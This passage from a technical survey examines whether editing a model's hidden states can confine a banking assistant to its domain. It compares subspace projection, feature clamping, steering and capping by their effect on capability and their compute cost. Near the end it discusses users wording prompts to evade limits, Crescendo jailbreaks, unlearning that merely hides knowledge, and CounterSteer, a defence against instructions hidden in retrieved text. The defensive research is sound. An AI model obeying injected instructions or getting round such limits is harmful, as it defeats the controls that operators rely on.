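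The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The tests covered harmful text and particular behaviours, so they don't show that a few neurons could identify or control a subject as broad as banking.

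### Projecting a model onto a single text

Recognition and control could both hold while containment failed. A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, came close to testing containment directly. The method has four steps:

1. Run a short text through Llama 3 8B and stack its hidden states, for every token at all 32 layers, into one table with 4,096 columns.
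2. Find the table's main directions by singular value decomposition, which works like the search for principal directions but without subtracting an average.
3. Keep the top n directions and project everything that each layer adds to the residual stream onto them, so that output = input + Pₙ f(input), where f is the layer's computation and Pₙ is the projection.
4. Search for the n at which the altered model gives the text as high a probability as the unaltered model does.

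For a short passage on the meaning of life, n was 1,886, or 46% of the model's dimensions. When tailcalled had the altered model continue the original prompt, it wrote lines such as "We is the meaning of life." With no prompt, it again wrote about ways to be happy, whereas the unaltered model usually produces mathematics exercises. The subspace evidently captured the topic, but nearly half of the model's dimensions weren't enough for correct grammar, even though the altered model gave the original passage its full probability. Success on the text used to build a subspace therefore doesn't reliably predict success on new text.

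tailcalled repeated the procedure on an explanation of relativity, a message congratulating a team and a list of English words with French translations, then measured how far the subspaces overlapped. The measure is ‖P₁P₂‖², the sum of the squared entries of the product of two projection matrices. For two subspaces with k dimensions each, it is k if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

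Chance alone produces a large overlap. Averaged over all possible orientations, a random projection P₂ equals (k/d) times the identity matrix. The expected overlap is therefore k/d times the sum of P₁'s diagonal entries, which is k:

k²/d = 1,886² / 4,096 ≈ 868.

The four texts needed subspaces of different sizes, so the formula becomes k₁k₂/d, which predicted the measured overlaps to within about 1%. The subspaces for texts that were all at least partly in English overlapped hardly more than random subspaces would.

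Two texts can have an overlap of 868 without sharing any direction. Two random subspaces of this size would almost certainly have no direction in common, since 1,886 + 1,886 is less than 4,096, but they would still overlap because they are tilted towards each other. Similarly, two random lines in a plane meet only at the origin, but the squared cosine of the angle between them averages ½, which is k²/d for k = 1 and d = 2.

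A direction unrelated to the meaning of life would still keep about 46% of its squared length, or about 68% of its length, after projection onto this subspace. If scoping a model to banking required a subspace this large, the projection could keep most of what distinguishes a poem.

Next, tailcalled had the model write 1,291 texts without a prompt, found the subspace for each, and estimated how many texts used each dimension. Some dimensions were used in practically every text, and even the least-used one was used in about half. Tailcalled takes this as evidence that Llama 3 8B has no domain-specific dimensions, only domain-biased ones, and reasons that the biased ones must exist because steering would otherwise never work.

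Most of the 1,291 texts were mathematics, which limits this conclusion. A dimension used only for the other subjects would have shown up as rarely used, and none did, but one used only for mathematics could have gone unnoticed. The counts also fit badly with the word "random" in the title. If each text's subspace were random, every dimension would be used for nearly the same number of texts, within a hundred or so. The counts instead range from half of the texts to nearly all of them, which suggests a common core of dimensions that every text needs.

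tailcalled calls the work "kind of a null result" from a few days of experiments by a beginner, and limits the claims to this method on this model. The method ranks directions by size instead of by their effect on the predictions, counts each as either used or unused, and pools all the layers, although a direction might mean different things in different layers. The pooling may matter less than feared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

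The figure of 1,886 also depends on the length of the text. A passage of about 70 tokens gives only about 2,300 hidden states over 32 layers, so it could not span more than that many dimensions, whatever its subject. A day of banking conversations would give far more hidden states, which could span every dimension of the hidden space.

By contrast, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* finds that models from several families, including Llama 3, use an extremely low-dimensional subspace to predict the next token for a given input. This is compatible with tailcalled's result, since each prediction may use only a few directions while a whole text uses many. A projection fixed in advance has to keep the directions for every prediction the assistant will make.

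### How much different subjects share

Three studies use other methods to measure how much subjects share within a model. *Less is MoE* (2026) trims a mixture-of-experts model separately for each task and compares which neurons remain. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons used for tasks in language, formal reasoning, physics and social understanding. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) compares the SAE features that dominate each of 128 experts in one layer of a Qwen3 model.

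| Study | What overlaps | Same area | Different areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is MoE* | Neurons that survive trimming | 65–70% | 54–64% |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | Neurons behind each task | 9–14% | 1–5% |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | Dominant features of each expert | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The overlap totals aren't comparable across studies, because the studies select very different shares of the model. Even random selections would overlap by whatever share of the neurons the trimming keeps. Within each study, however, related tasks overlap more than unrelated ones, modestly when the selection is broad and severalfold when it covers only the most characteristic parts. Subjects probably have specialised parts on top of a large common base.

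The second study provides the best support for containment. Replacing the activity of the 0.1% of neurons most important to an area reduced the model's accuracy more on tasks in that area than on others. Including the overlaps, the difference had the expected sign in all twelve comparisons and was statistically significant in ten. But this shows only that the model needs those neurons for tasks in the area. Containment also requires that the model can do those tasks without the other neurons.

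The specialised parts may not match a bank's idea of a domain either. Even among the 20 pairs of Qwen3 experts with the most similar features, shared features made up a median of only 12% of either expert's set. Those experts specialise more finely than by domain. Specialised parts can also differ between languages. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) looks for the parts of a model most associated with mathematics or science in each of 11 languages. It finds partial overlap between the two subjects within a language and generally low overlap between languages, so a subspace fitted to English banking questions might fail for customers who write in Arabic.

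The base that domains share can include persona as well as grammar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds four persona directions separately in each of several domains, in a model with 5,120 dimensions. Random sets of four directions would have an average squared cosine of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much, or about 0.51. A bank's assistant would therefore probably share much of its character with assistants for other subjects.

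### Why containment is unlikely

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has a useful notation for such sharing. It studies directions that separate true statements from false ones. Classifiers trained in one domain could work perfectly in others, yet after 21 general directions were removed, directions specific to single domains remained. The paper divides the hidden space into parts according to which domains use them. Banking and poetry would have three parts, one that only banking uses (V_B), one that only poetry uses (V_P), and one that both use (V_BP).

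A banking answer needs both V_B and V_BP, the part banking shares with the forbidden subject, so strict containment requires V_BP to be empty. It can't be, because both subjects need grammar. If the forbidden subject is physics homework, V_BP also includes arithmetic, since working out a 2% fee on £340 takes the same multiplication as a physics problem. If the forbidden subject is chess, V_BP includes step-by-step reasoning, since comparing two accounts takes the same kind of reasoning as comparing two moves.

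Grammar seems to take up few dimensions of the hidden state. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) finds that grammatical features lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and that an edit to BERT's last layer could disable noun-verb agreement with little other effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. A bank could therefore add grammar to its subspace without enlarging it much. The damage from erasing parts of speech with LEACE suggests that the bank couldn't leave grammar out.

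Facts overlap in less predictable ways. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Text about banking can also include customers called John, and a payment dispute can mention any product, place or person.

A retaining projection might not need strict containment. It would be enough if every forbidden subject needed something outside V_B and V_BP, as poetry may need V_P for rhyme. This condition is more plausible, but it has to hold for every subject except banking, and it would probably fail for easy requests. An assistant that explains foreign transaction fees has to know about countries and currencies and be able to multiply, which is most of what it needs to help with a child's geography or arithmetic homework.

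Training a model to forget a subject faces a similar difficulty. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This may be because hiding knowledge is easier to learn than removing it, but the result doesn't suggest that the knowledge has a separate store that a developer could delete.

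### What would revive containment

Recent work on neurons has strengthened the case for specialised parts. One of tailcalled's explanations for the Llama result is superposition, the idea that a network with too little room stores unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that most neurons have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

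inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 22% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Even if each neuron served only one domain, that wouldn't give a domain its own subspace. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. If banking had 5,000 neurons of its own in a model with 4,096 dimensions, their output vectors could point in enough different directions to fill the entire space, and projecting onto that space would remove nothing. To use this specialisation, a developer would have to switch individual neurons on and off instead of projecting the hidden state.

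To make containment by subspace plausible again, someone would have to run tailcalled's experiment on a real domain. They would fit a subspace at each layer to half of a bank's conversations, then have the projected model answer questions from the other half. Those answers would need to stay as good as before, while answers about insurance, poetry and school arithmetic became useless. They would also need to test a subspace of the same size fitted to general text. If it preserved the banking answers equally well, the banking subspace would be working because of its size and the common base, not because of anything specific to banking.

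## What the methods cost in capability and compute

A scoped model has to answer permitted questions as well as it did before. BankHelper could lose all its knowledge of anatomy without harming the bank, but it still has to calculate a 2% fee and explain the result clearly. Few studies of edits to hidden states measure performance on such specific tasks, and most use general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. A low score on those tests matters to a bank mainly when the edit was unrelated to the subjects tested, because banking answers would then probably suffer too.

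### Clamping a refusal feature

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. To find the feature, they trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the hidden states after the model's sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and fewer than 100 features were active on two or more tokens of the refusal. They tried clamping candidates from this group at an activation of 12, counted refusals on 250 sample prompts, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

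The table compares two clamp values with the unedited model and with a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before responding. WildGuard and XSTest each contain harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards harmful content over several turns.

| Measure | Unedited | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
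| Harmful prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
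| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The system prompt barely lowered the knowledge and mathematics scores, although it too made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Clamping at 12 cut the mathematics score by more than half. It also lowered the MMLU score to not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the clamped model chose option C much more often than any other.

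O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain these losses. Poor reconstruction of the hidden state does not explain them either, because they added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They also clamped a different feature, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and accuracy sometimes fell even further. With that feature clamped, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This experiment is closer to scoping than the refusal test is, because it pushes the model towards a subject. A bank that clamped a banking feature to keep its assistant on topic might damage even the assistant's answers about banking.

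Phi-3 Mini is a small model from 2024, and the SAE was small too, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE with finer features might do less damage. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where a clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU from 68% to 59%. The paper also reports that the clamp lowered Llama's mathematics score from 78.85% to 60.65%, but it gives the same 60.65% for refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, so one of the two may be a copying error.

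### Why stronger edits cost more

Raising the clamp on a refusal feature from 10 to 12 made the edit a fifth larger on nearly every token of a mathematics problem, because the feature is normally inactive there. But the drop in the MMLU score roughly tripled, from 10 points to 33, and the drop in the GSM8K score grew from 12.5 points to 47.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, published in February, explain such losses by separating two effects of an edit. Preference is the model's leaning towards a concept, and utility is its ability to give a coherent answer to the request at all. To measure them, they take two answers to the same query, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

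preference = ln(p₊ / p₋) and utility = ln[(p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋)].

Suppose that p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.1 before steering, and 0.19 and 0.01 afterwards. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.9, but the combined probability of the two sensible answers drops from 0.4 to 0.2, so utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4. The model has become more likely to write something other than these two answers, even though the steering would look successful judged by the ratio alone.

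In tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference at first rose in proportion to the steering strength m, then flattened. Utility was highest near m = 0, stayed high over a narrow range and then declined. The researchers found similar curves when they scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down, so the trade-off is not limited to steering.

Their explanation, validity decay, rests on the activation manifold. They assume a function V(h) that runs from 0 to 1 and says how reliably the later layers can use a hidden state. It is highest near the manifold and falls with distance from it. Steering by mΔh gives an average validity of

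D(m) = average of V(h + mΔh)

over ordinary inputs. They assume that D falls as the push grows and takes both preference and utility down with it, which would explain why pushing harder eventually stops strengthening the concept. Xu and colleagues modelled D with a smooth curve that peaks where the steered path meets the manifold, and the resulting formulas fitted their measurements closely.

A close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. The paper assumes that lost validity accounts for most of the lost ability, but other mechanisms could also produce a smooth decline on either side of zero. For example, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the features behind refusal may be entangled with general ability, so that any edit to them would do some harm. The cause affects which remedies could work. Denoising repair, for instance, might restore an ability lost because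 states have left the manifold, but it could not separate two abilities that share a direction.

BarrierSteer halved Qwen2 1.5B's mathematics score, and Tran and colleagues measured almost the same drop at a tenth of the usual strength and at ten times that strength. How far the method moves the hidden states therefore does not easily explain the drop alone.

### Editing only when the state calls for it

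If large edits do the damage, a developer can reduce it by editing fewer states, or by moving each one less. Researchers who steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty compared three rules, all of which push states along an honesty direction v. Two of the rules first compute the dot product p = h · v and compare it with a boundary b between the typical values for honest and dishonest text:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every state.
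- Target steering acts only if p is below b, and moves p to a fixed value well inside the honest range.
- Mirror steering also acts only if p is below b, but moves p across the boundary by an amount proportional to its distance from b.

On a test whose instructions pressed the model to lie about facts it could state correctly, its honesty score was 54% without steering, 77% with uniform steering, 81% with target steering and 76% with mirror steering. The methods differed far more in how they affected answers to everyday requests. A judge compared these answers with the unsteered model's, and a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The judge preferred the steered answers in about 42% of comparisons for mirror steering, and about 9% each for uniform and target steering.

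Target steering reduced the model's ability because ordinary answers, which have little to do with honesty, had dot products near or below the boundary. If the boundary b is 0 and the target is 5, a harmless state with dot product p = −0.1 moves by 5.1, while a full reflection would move it by only 0.2, to 0.1. Target steering preserved ability on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the damage depends on where the dot products of ordinary text fall relative to the boundary.

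A conditional edit can harm a bank's model as much as an unconditional one if its threshold falls in the middle of the values that normal banking text produces and its correction is large. Activation capping makes a smaller correction than target steering because it moves a state only as far as the threshold.

### Editing only a few tokens

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, from May 2026, limits the edit by position instead, changing the hidden states of only a few prompt tokens. The model stores values as it processes each token and uses them when writing later words, so these changes influence the whole reply without any edits to the reply itself. In most tests, the best version edited the first two and last two tokens of the prompt.

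The researchers trained vectors for 50 concepts and measured how each affected scores on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the GSM8K score.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% / 79.0% | 74.0% / 93.0% | 74.0% / 97.0% |
| Written prompt | 53.7% / 61.0% | 62.1% / 88.6% | 63.8% / 93.4% |
| Steering every token | 41.5% / 10.7% | 54.2% / 8.6% | 41.1% / 6.6% |
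| Steering four prompt tokens | 52.9% / 50.5% | 55.4% / 68.4% | 58.4% / 78.2% |

Steering every token cut the models' mathematics scores by at least 86% relative to the original scores. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes the losses as 68% to 90% for vectors that act on every token and 18% to 29% for vectors that act only on the prompt, but these figures are differences in percentage points.

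Some loss was unavoidable because the task required a model to mention an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while solving the problem. The written prompt also required this, but it caused the smallest loss on all three models. BankHelper does not have to mention an unrelated concept when a customer asks about a fee, so its losses might be smaller.

Editing so few tokens also weakened control in some cases. On mathematics prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompt-only steering produced the target concepts less successfully than full steering in both Gemma models, but more successfully in Qwen2.5 32B. With short prompts and a different training method, prompt-only steering scored slightly higher than a written prompt on the smallest of the three models (0.80 against 0.70 out of 2) and the largest (1.10 against 1.06), but lower on the middle one.

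*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) protects a model from instructions hidden in web pages and other retrieved text. It always subtracts a fixed direction from every retrieved token, but leaves the user's message and the model's reply unchanged. Five open models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks, after allowing for differences in typography. The losses were larger on some tasks that required reasoning about the edited text. An edit to stop a bank's assistant from answering off-topic requests would have to act on the customer's message, which the assistant has to reason about.

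### What a multiple-choice test can miss

A multiple-choice question usually depends on one token, the letter of the answer. A model with damaged hidden states may still rank the right letter first but be unable to write a sound paragraph. If an edit gave each token an independent 0.5% chance of a serious error, a one-letter answer would rarely be affected, but a 200-token explanation would have a 63% chance of at least one error.

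*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (November 2026), reported that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The team tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to eight billion parameters. No single steering intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

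Other studies found similar results. Steering Gemma 2 9B at every token lowered its score by 20 points on MMLU and by 84 on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working. Tran and colleagues' comparison of safety methods also includes such cases. The table adds methods from that comparison to the results for SaP and BarrierSteer given earlier. Each cell shows the share of school mathematics problems solved, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

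| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Ministral 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 28% | 64% / 20% | 21% / 42% | 25% / 28% |
| Safety reminders in the prompt | 73% / 39% | 68% / 22% | 10% / 68% | 31% / 36% |
| Circuit breakers | 73% / 35% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 42% | 27% / 27% |
| Steering by addition | 74% / 31% | 65% / 17% | 21% / 42% | 12% / 32% |
| Deleting one direction | 50% / 43% | 64% / 17% | 20% / 49% | 13% / 35% |
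| ReFT-r1 | 74% / 37% | 65% / 15% | 22% / 47% | 23% / 77% |

Deleting a direction halved Qwen2's mathematics score but lowered its MMLU score by less than one point, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed the damage. The same edit lowered Gemma's mathematics score by a third and Ministral's by almost nothing, so a result on one model is a poor guide to the next. Prompts can also make a model less useful. The safety reminders halved Llama 2's mathematics score and made it refuse two-thirds of harmless prompts.

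### Why capping did less damage

Lu and colleagues' activation caps caused no overall loss on four benchmarks, including two that require written answers, GSM8K and the instruction-following test IFEval. The contrast with Phi-3 Mini probably has several causes. The clamp acted on nearly every token of a mathematics problem and added the full amount each time, whereas the cap didn't change states already past its threshold, and most of its corrections were probably small.

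The choice of direction matters as much as the rule applied to it. A model solving a mathematics problem is normally in its default character, so its hidden states are already near the end of the axis where the cap would keep them. It is not normally refusing, so a lower limit on the refusal feature would have done as much harm as the clamp. BankHelper's developer would need a direction on which banking answers already score highly.

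The models also differed. Lu and colleagues used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and chose their settings partly by benchmark scores. No study has run the same tests on both edits in the same model, so the contribution of each difference is unknown. None of the four benchmarks uses a judge to compare everyday answers, the test on which two of the honesty rules did badly.

Editing can also improve a model. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that often got stuck in loops while solving mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a direction that isolates looping and used it to change some of the model's weights, which significantly improved its mathematics performance.

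### Counting operations

Most edits need little arithmetic compared with running the model. Deleting one direction means computing h − u(u · h). The dot product takes d multiplications and almost as many additions. Multiplying u by the result takes another d operations, and subtracting that vector from h takes d more, so the total is about 4d. Capping takes about the same number, plus one comparison.

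Projecting a hidden state h onto k directions as U(Uᵀh) takes about 4dk operations, 2dk for each multiplication. Multiplying h by a full d × d matrix, as an unsimplified conceptor does, takes about 2d². The two counts are equal when k = d/2. For larger k, storing the projection as one matrix takes fewer operations, as does computing the part to be removed and subtracting it.

An SAE with D features takes about 2dD operations to encode a state and up to 2dD to decode it, for a total of up to about 4dD. Skipping inactive features in the decoder saves nearly half of that. Clamping a single feature may take far fewer operations, because the edit h + (c − z_j)d_j requires only that feature's value. If the SAE computes each feature separately, computing the value takes 2d operations and the edit takes another 2d. The SAE in the Phi-3 study kept only the 32 largest features, so clamping the refusal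 feature required computing all the features to check whether it was among those 32.

An eight-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token, because it uses almost every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. With d = 4,096, an edit at one layer adds the following:

| Edit | Formula | Operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 4d | 16,384 | 0.0001% |
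| Ten directions | 4dk | 163,840 | 0.001% |
| 1,886 directions | 4dk | 30.9 million | 0.19% |
| Full matrix | 2d² | 33.6 million | 0.21% |
| SAE with 16,384 features | 4dD | 268 million | 1.7% |
| SAE with 131,072 features | 4dD | 2.1 billion | 13% |

The figure of 1,886 is the size of the subspace that tailcalled found for one short text. A projection that large adds only 0.2% to the model's arithmetic. Repeating an edit at all 32 layers takes 32 times as much arithmetic, which is still trivial for a single direction but amounts to 54% of the model's arithmetic for the smaller SAE.

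The alternatives vary just as widely in compute. A linear probe needs one dot product, about 8,200 operations. A separate guard model with one billion parameters needs about two billion operations for each token it reads, or 12.5% of the main model's compute. A guard as large as the main model doubles the total.

A longer prompt takes more compute because the model has to process it, and 500 tokens of instructions take about as much arithmetic as 500 tokens of reply. If the instructions come before the customer's message, a server can store the result and reuse it for every customer. But it has to process a reminder placed after the message, such as P-ground, every time.

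After that, every new token consults the stored prompt. At each layer this takes about 4d operations per stored token, so 500 tokens across 32 layers add

4 × 4,096 × 500 × 32 ≈ 262 million

operations, or 1.6%. A 500-token prompt therefore adds about as much to each token as the smaller SAE does at one layer, and thousands of times as much as capping one direction at one layer.

### Folding a projection into the weights

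Some edits need no extra arithmetic at all. Suppose that a layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W and software then applies a projection P. Since

P(Wx) = (PW)x,

a developer can compute PW once and store it in place of W. For example, let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let P set the second entry to zero. If x = (1, 1), then Wx = (3, 7) and the projection gives (3, 0). The rows of PW are (1, 2) and (0, 0), and multiplying by x gives (3, 0) directly.

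To keep a direction out of the residual stream entirely, the developer has to apply P to the token embeddings and to every weight matrix and bias that writes to the stream. A centred projection also needs the constant (I − P)μ added to each projected embedding. A projection at one middle layer is harder to fold into the weights, because changing the matrices that write to the stream before that layer would also change the input to the earlier layers.

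Fixed steering is simpler. As Xu and colleagues note, adding αv to the output of a layer is the same as changing the layer's fixed offset b:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

A weight change can even make the strength depend on the input. If s is another fixed vector, then

(W + vsᵀ)x = Wx + (s · x)v,

which pushes the state along v by an amount proportional to s · x. ZhiW shows that GPT-6 Astra's change to Qwen3.5-0.8B was of this type, and so was a form of steering rather than a new way of programming weights.

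A cap cannot be folded into the weights like this, because the amount it moves a state is not proportional to anything in the input. With a lower limit of 5, a state with a dot product of 2 moves by 3, and a state with a dot product of 8 does not move. A fixed matrix and offset that matched the cap on both states would move the state halfway between them by the average, 1.5, but the cap does not move that state because its dot product is already 5. The same argument applies to CAST, barriers and any other edit that switches on at a threshold. Edits limited to certain tokens cannot be folded in either, because every token passes through the same weights.

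Folding the edits into the weights lets the model run on ordinary serving software with no extra code, but it is less flexible than editing at run time. A bank with five assistants would need five copies of the model, each about 16 gigabytes for eight billion parameters stored at two bytes each, whereas assistants that use run-time edits can share one copy.

### Measured delay

The delay a method adds is not always proportional to the arithmetic it adds, because software has to start each small calculation separately, and starting it may take longer than the calculation itself. Tran and colleagues timed the corrections in BarrierSteer and SaP on Qwen2 1.5B. They counted only tokens that needed correcting, so the last column gives the delay for a 200-token reply in which every token needs correcting.

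| Method | Milliseconds per corrected token | Delay over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SaP, 100 solver steps | 190.7 | 38 seconds |
| SaP, one solver step | 140.0 | 28 seconds |
| BarrierSteer, full quadratic program | 33.8 | 6.8 seconds |
| BarrierSteer, two most violated barriers | 29.5 | 5.9 seconds |
| BarrierSteer, merged barriers | 2.4 | 0.5 seconds |

Cutting SaP from 100 steps to one reduced the time it took by only about a quarter, so most of its delay had other causes. BarrierSteer's versions differ from each other by more than a developer could save by reducing an edit from ten directions to one.

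Whether 2.4 milliseconds per correction is negligible, as Tran and colleagues call it, depends on how fast the model runs. Qwen2 1.5B has about three gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, so a graphics processor that reads two terabytes a second needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to read them for each token. Ordinary software usually runs much slower than this limit allows, but on a fast server, correcting every token could still slow the reply noticeably. If only one token in twenty needed correcting, the average delay would fall to 0.12 milliseconds per token, plus the time taken to check the others.

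The rival methods add delay at different points. A probe that reads the query can trigger the fixed apology before the model writes anything, which saves the compute needed to generate a reply. A model steered to refuse still has to generate the refusal. A guard that checks finished replies has to wait for the last word, so the customer cannot watch the text appear. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply would stay hidden for four seconds before the check even began. If the guard rejects the reply, the bank has also paid to generate text that nobody sees, and VALID may generate and reject several replies before it declines.

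### Preparation and access

Most edits take more work before deployment than after it. A developer has to collect examples, compute a direction and choose where and how strongly to apply it. In a 32-layer model, trying 13 strengths at each of the middle 16 layers gives 208 settings. With 100 test questions per setting, a person or a program has to grade 20,800 replies.

These settings seldom transfer between models. The honesty direction worked best near layer 26 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B but near layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Russinovich fits a new direction for each model and keeps it only if it passes causal and capability tests chosen in advance.

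*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reduces the search for a steering strength, which usually requires hundreds of sample replies for every vector, by training the strength together with the direction. This joint training is unstable unless the two learning rates, which set how far each value moves at each step, are balanced. A mathematical analysis of very wide models showed that the product of the two rates should stay constant as d grows. Using a common method for setting the direction's starting values, the researchers let the direction's rate shrink as 1/√d and the strength's rate grow as √d. Developers still have to tune the starting values and rates once for each layer of a model, but can then reuse them for every new vector. Training used 72 examples per concept.

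A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labelled examples, but someone has to train it and then find the right feature. Steering with the model's own neurons may take the least preparation. Shone and Dunlap did this without a trained dictionary or labelled examples, though someone still has to choose the neurons and the steering strength.

A written prompt needs no search over layers, and a bank can move it to a new model in an afternoon, although it still has to test the result. Fine-tuning and edits both have to be redone for each new model, but a supplier may offer fine-tuning as a service. Edits at run time require serving software that exposes the hidden states. CounterSteer also needs the positions where retrieved text begins and ends. If a bank would otherwise rent a stronger commercial model, editing also means accepting the lower quality of the best model it can run itself.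 That loss in quality may well be larger than the effect of the edit.

### Costs by method

The operation counts below are for an eight-billion-parameter model with d = 4,096, and the counts for edits are per layer. A dash marks a figure missing from this comparison, though others may have measured it.

| Method | Effect on ability | Extra arithmetic per token | Measured delay | Access to internals |
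|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Little change in Phi-3 Mini; Llama 2's mathematics halved | 1.6% for 500 stored tokens | – | No |
| Fine-tuning | Permitted answers improved in Yunis and colleagues' tests | None | – | Weights, or a supplier's service |
| Separate guard model | Answers unchanged unless wrongly rejected | 12.5% for one billion parameters | – | No |
| Linear probe | Answers unchanged unless wrongly rejected | 0.00005% | – | Yes |
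| Deleting one direction | Mathematics score fell by a third in Gemma 2 9B, barely in Ministral 8B | 0.0001%, or none if folded in | – | Yes |
| Retaining projection to one domain | – | Up to 0.21% | – | Yes |
| Steering every token | Mathematics score fell by 68 to 90 points | Under 0.0001%, or none if folded in | – | Yes |
| Steering four prompt tokens | Mathematics score fell by 18 to 29 points | Under 0.0001%, on four tokens only | – | Yes |
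| Activation capping | No overall loss on four benchmarks | 0.0001% | – | Yes |
| Clamping an SAE feature | MMLU fell by 10 to 33 points in Phi-3 Mini | 0.0001% to 1.7% with 16,384 features | – | Yes |
| SaP | Little change in three models; Qwen2's mathematics halved | – | 140 to 191 ms per corrected token | Yes |
| BarrierSteer, merged barriers | Little change in three models; Qwen2's mathematics halved | – | 2.4 ms per corrected token | Yes |
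| Denoising repair | Prediction loss rose by 0.05 on ordinary text | – | – | Yes |

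## Whether the limits hold against evasion and unfamiliar inputs

The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that a limit inside the model should be harder for users to override with instructions than a rule in its prompt. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) make this argument in *Antidistillation is Cheap* for companies that want to stop competitors from training models on their replies. When a detector flags a user, their software steers the replies into an odd style, such as dense jargon, that makes poor training data. An instruction to use plain English cancelled the jargon when it had been requested in a prompt, but not when it was produced by steering.

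Their evidence is one pair of replies to different questions, one about babysitting pay and the other apparently about saving for a wallet. The steering also acted regardless of what the flagged user wrote, whereas a customer could look for wording that doesn't trigger BankHelper's limit.

A limit can fail when a user words a prompt to evade it, when an honest customer sends a kind of text that the developer didn't use to set it, or when the model's later layers or later words undo the edit to its hidden states. Anyone who controls the weights can remove the edit, so these methods suit models that a company hosts itself.

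### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

The most thorough recent test is of CounterSteer, Russinovich's defence against instructions hidden in retrieved text, published in September 2026. It is designed for agents, which are models that use tools such as an email reader, and is meant to make them treat such text as information instead of an order. Russinovich finds a direction for each model as follows:

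1. Build pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the model follows an instruction in the retrieved text. Across the pairs, vary how much authority the instruction claims and whether the user has told the model to obey the text.
2. Average the hidden states over each instruction, and subtract group averages so that the text's subject cannot affect the result.
3. Subtract the average for resisted instructions from the average for followed ones, which gives a direction d at each layer.
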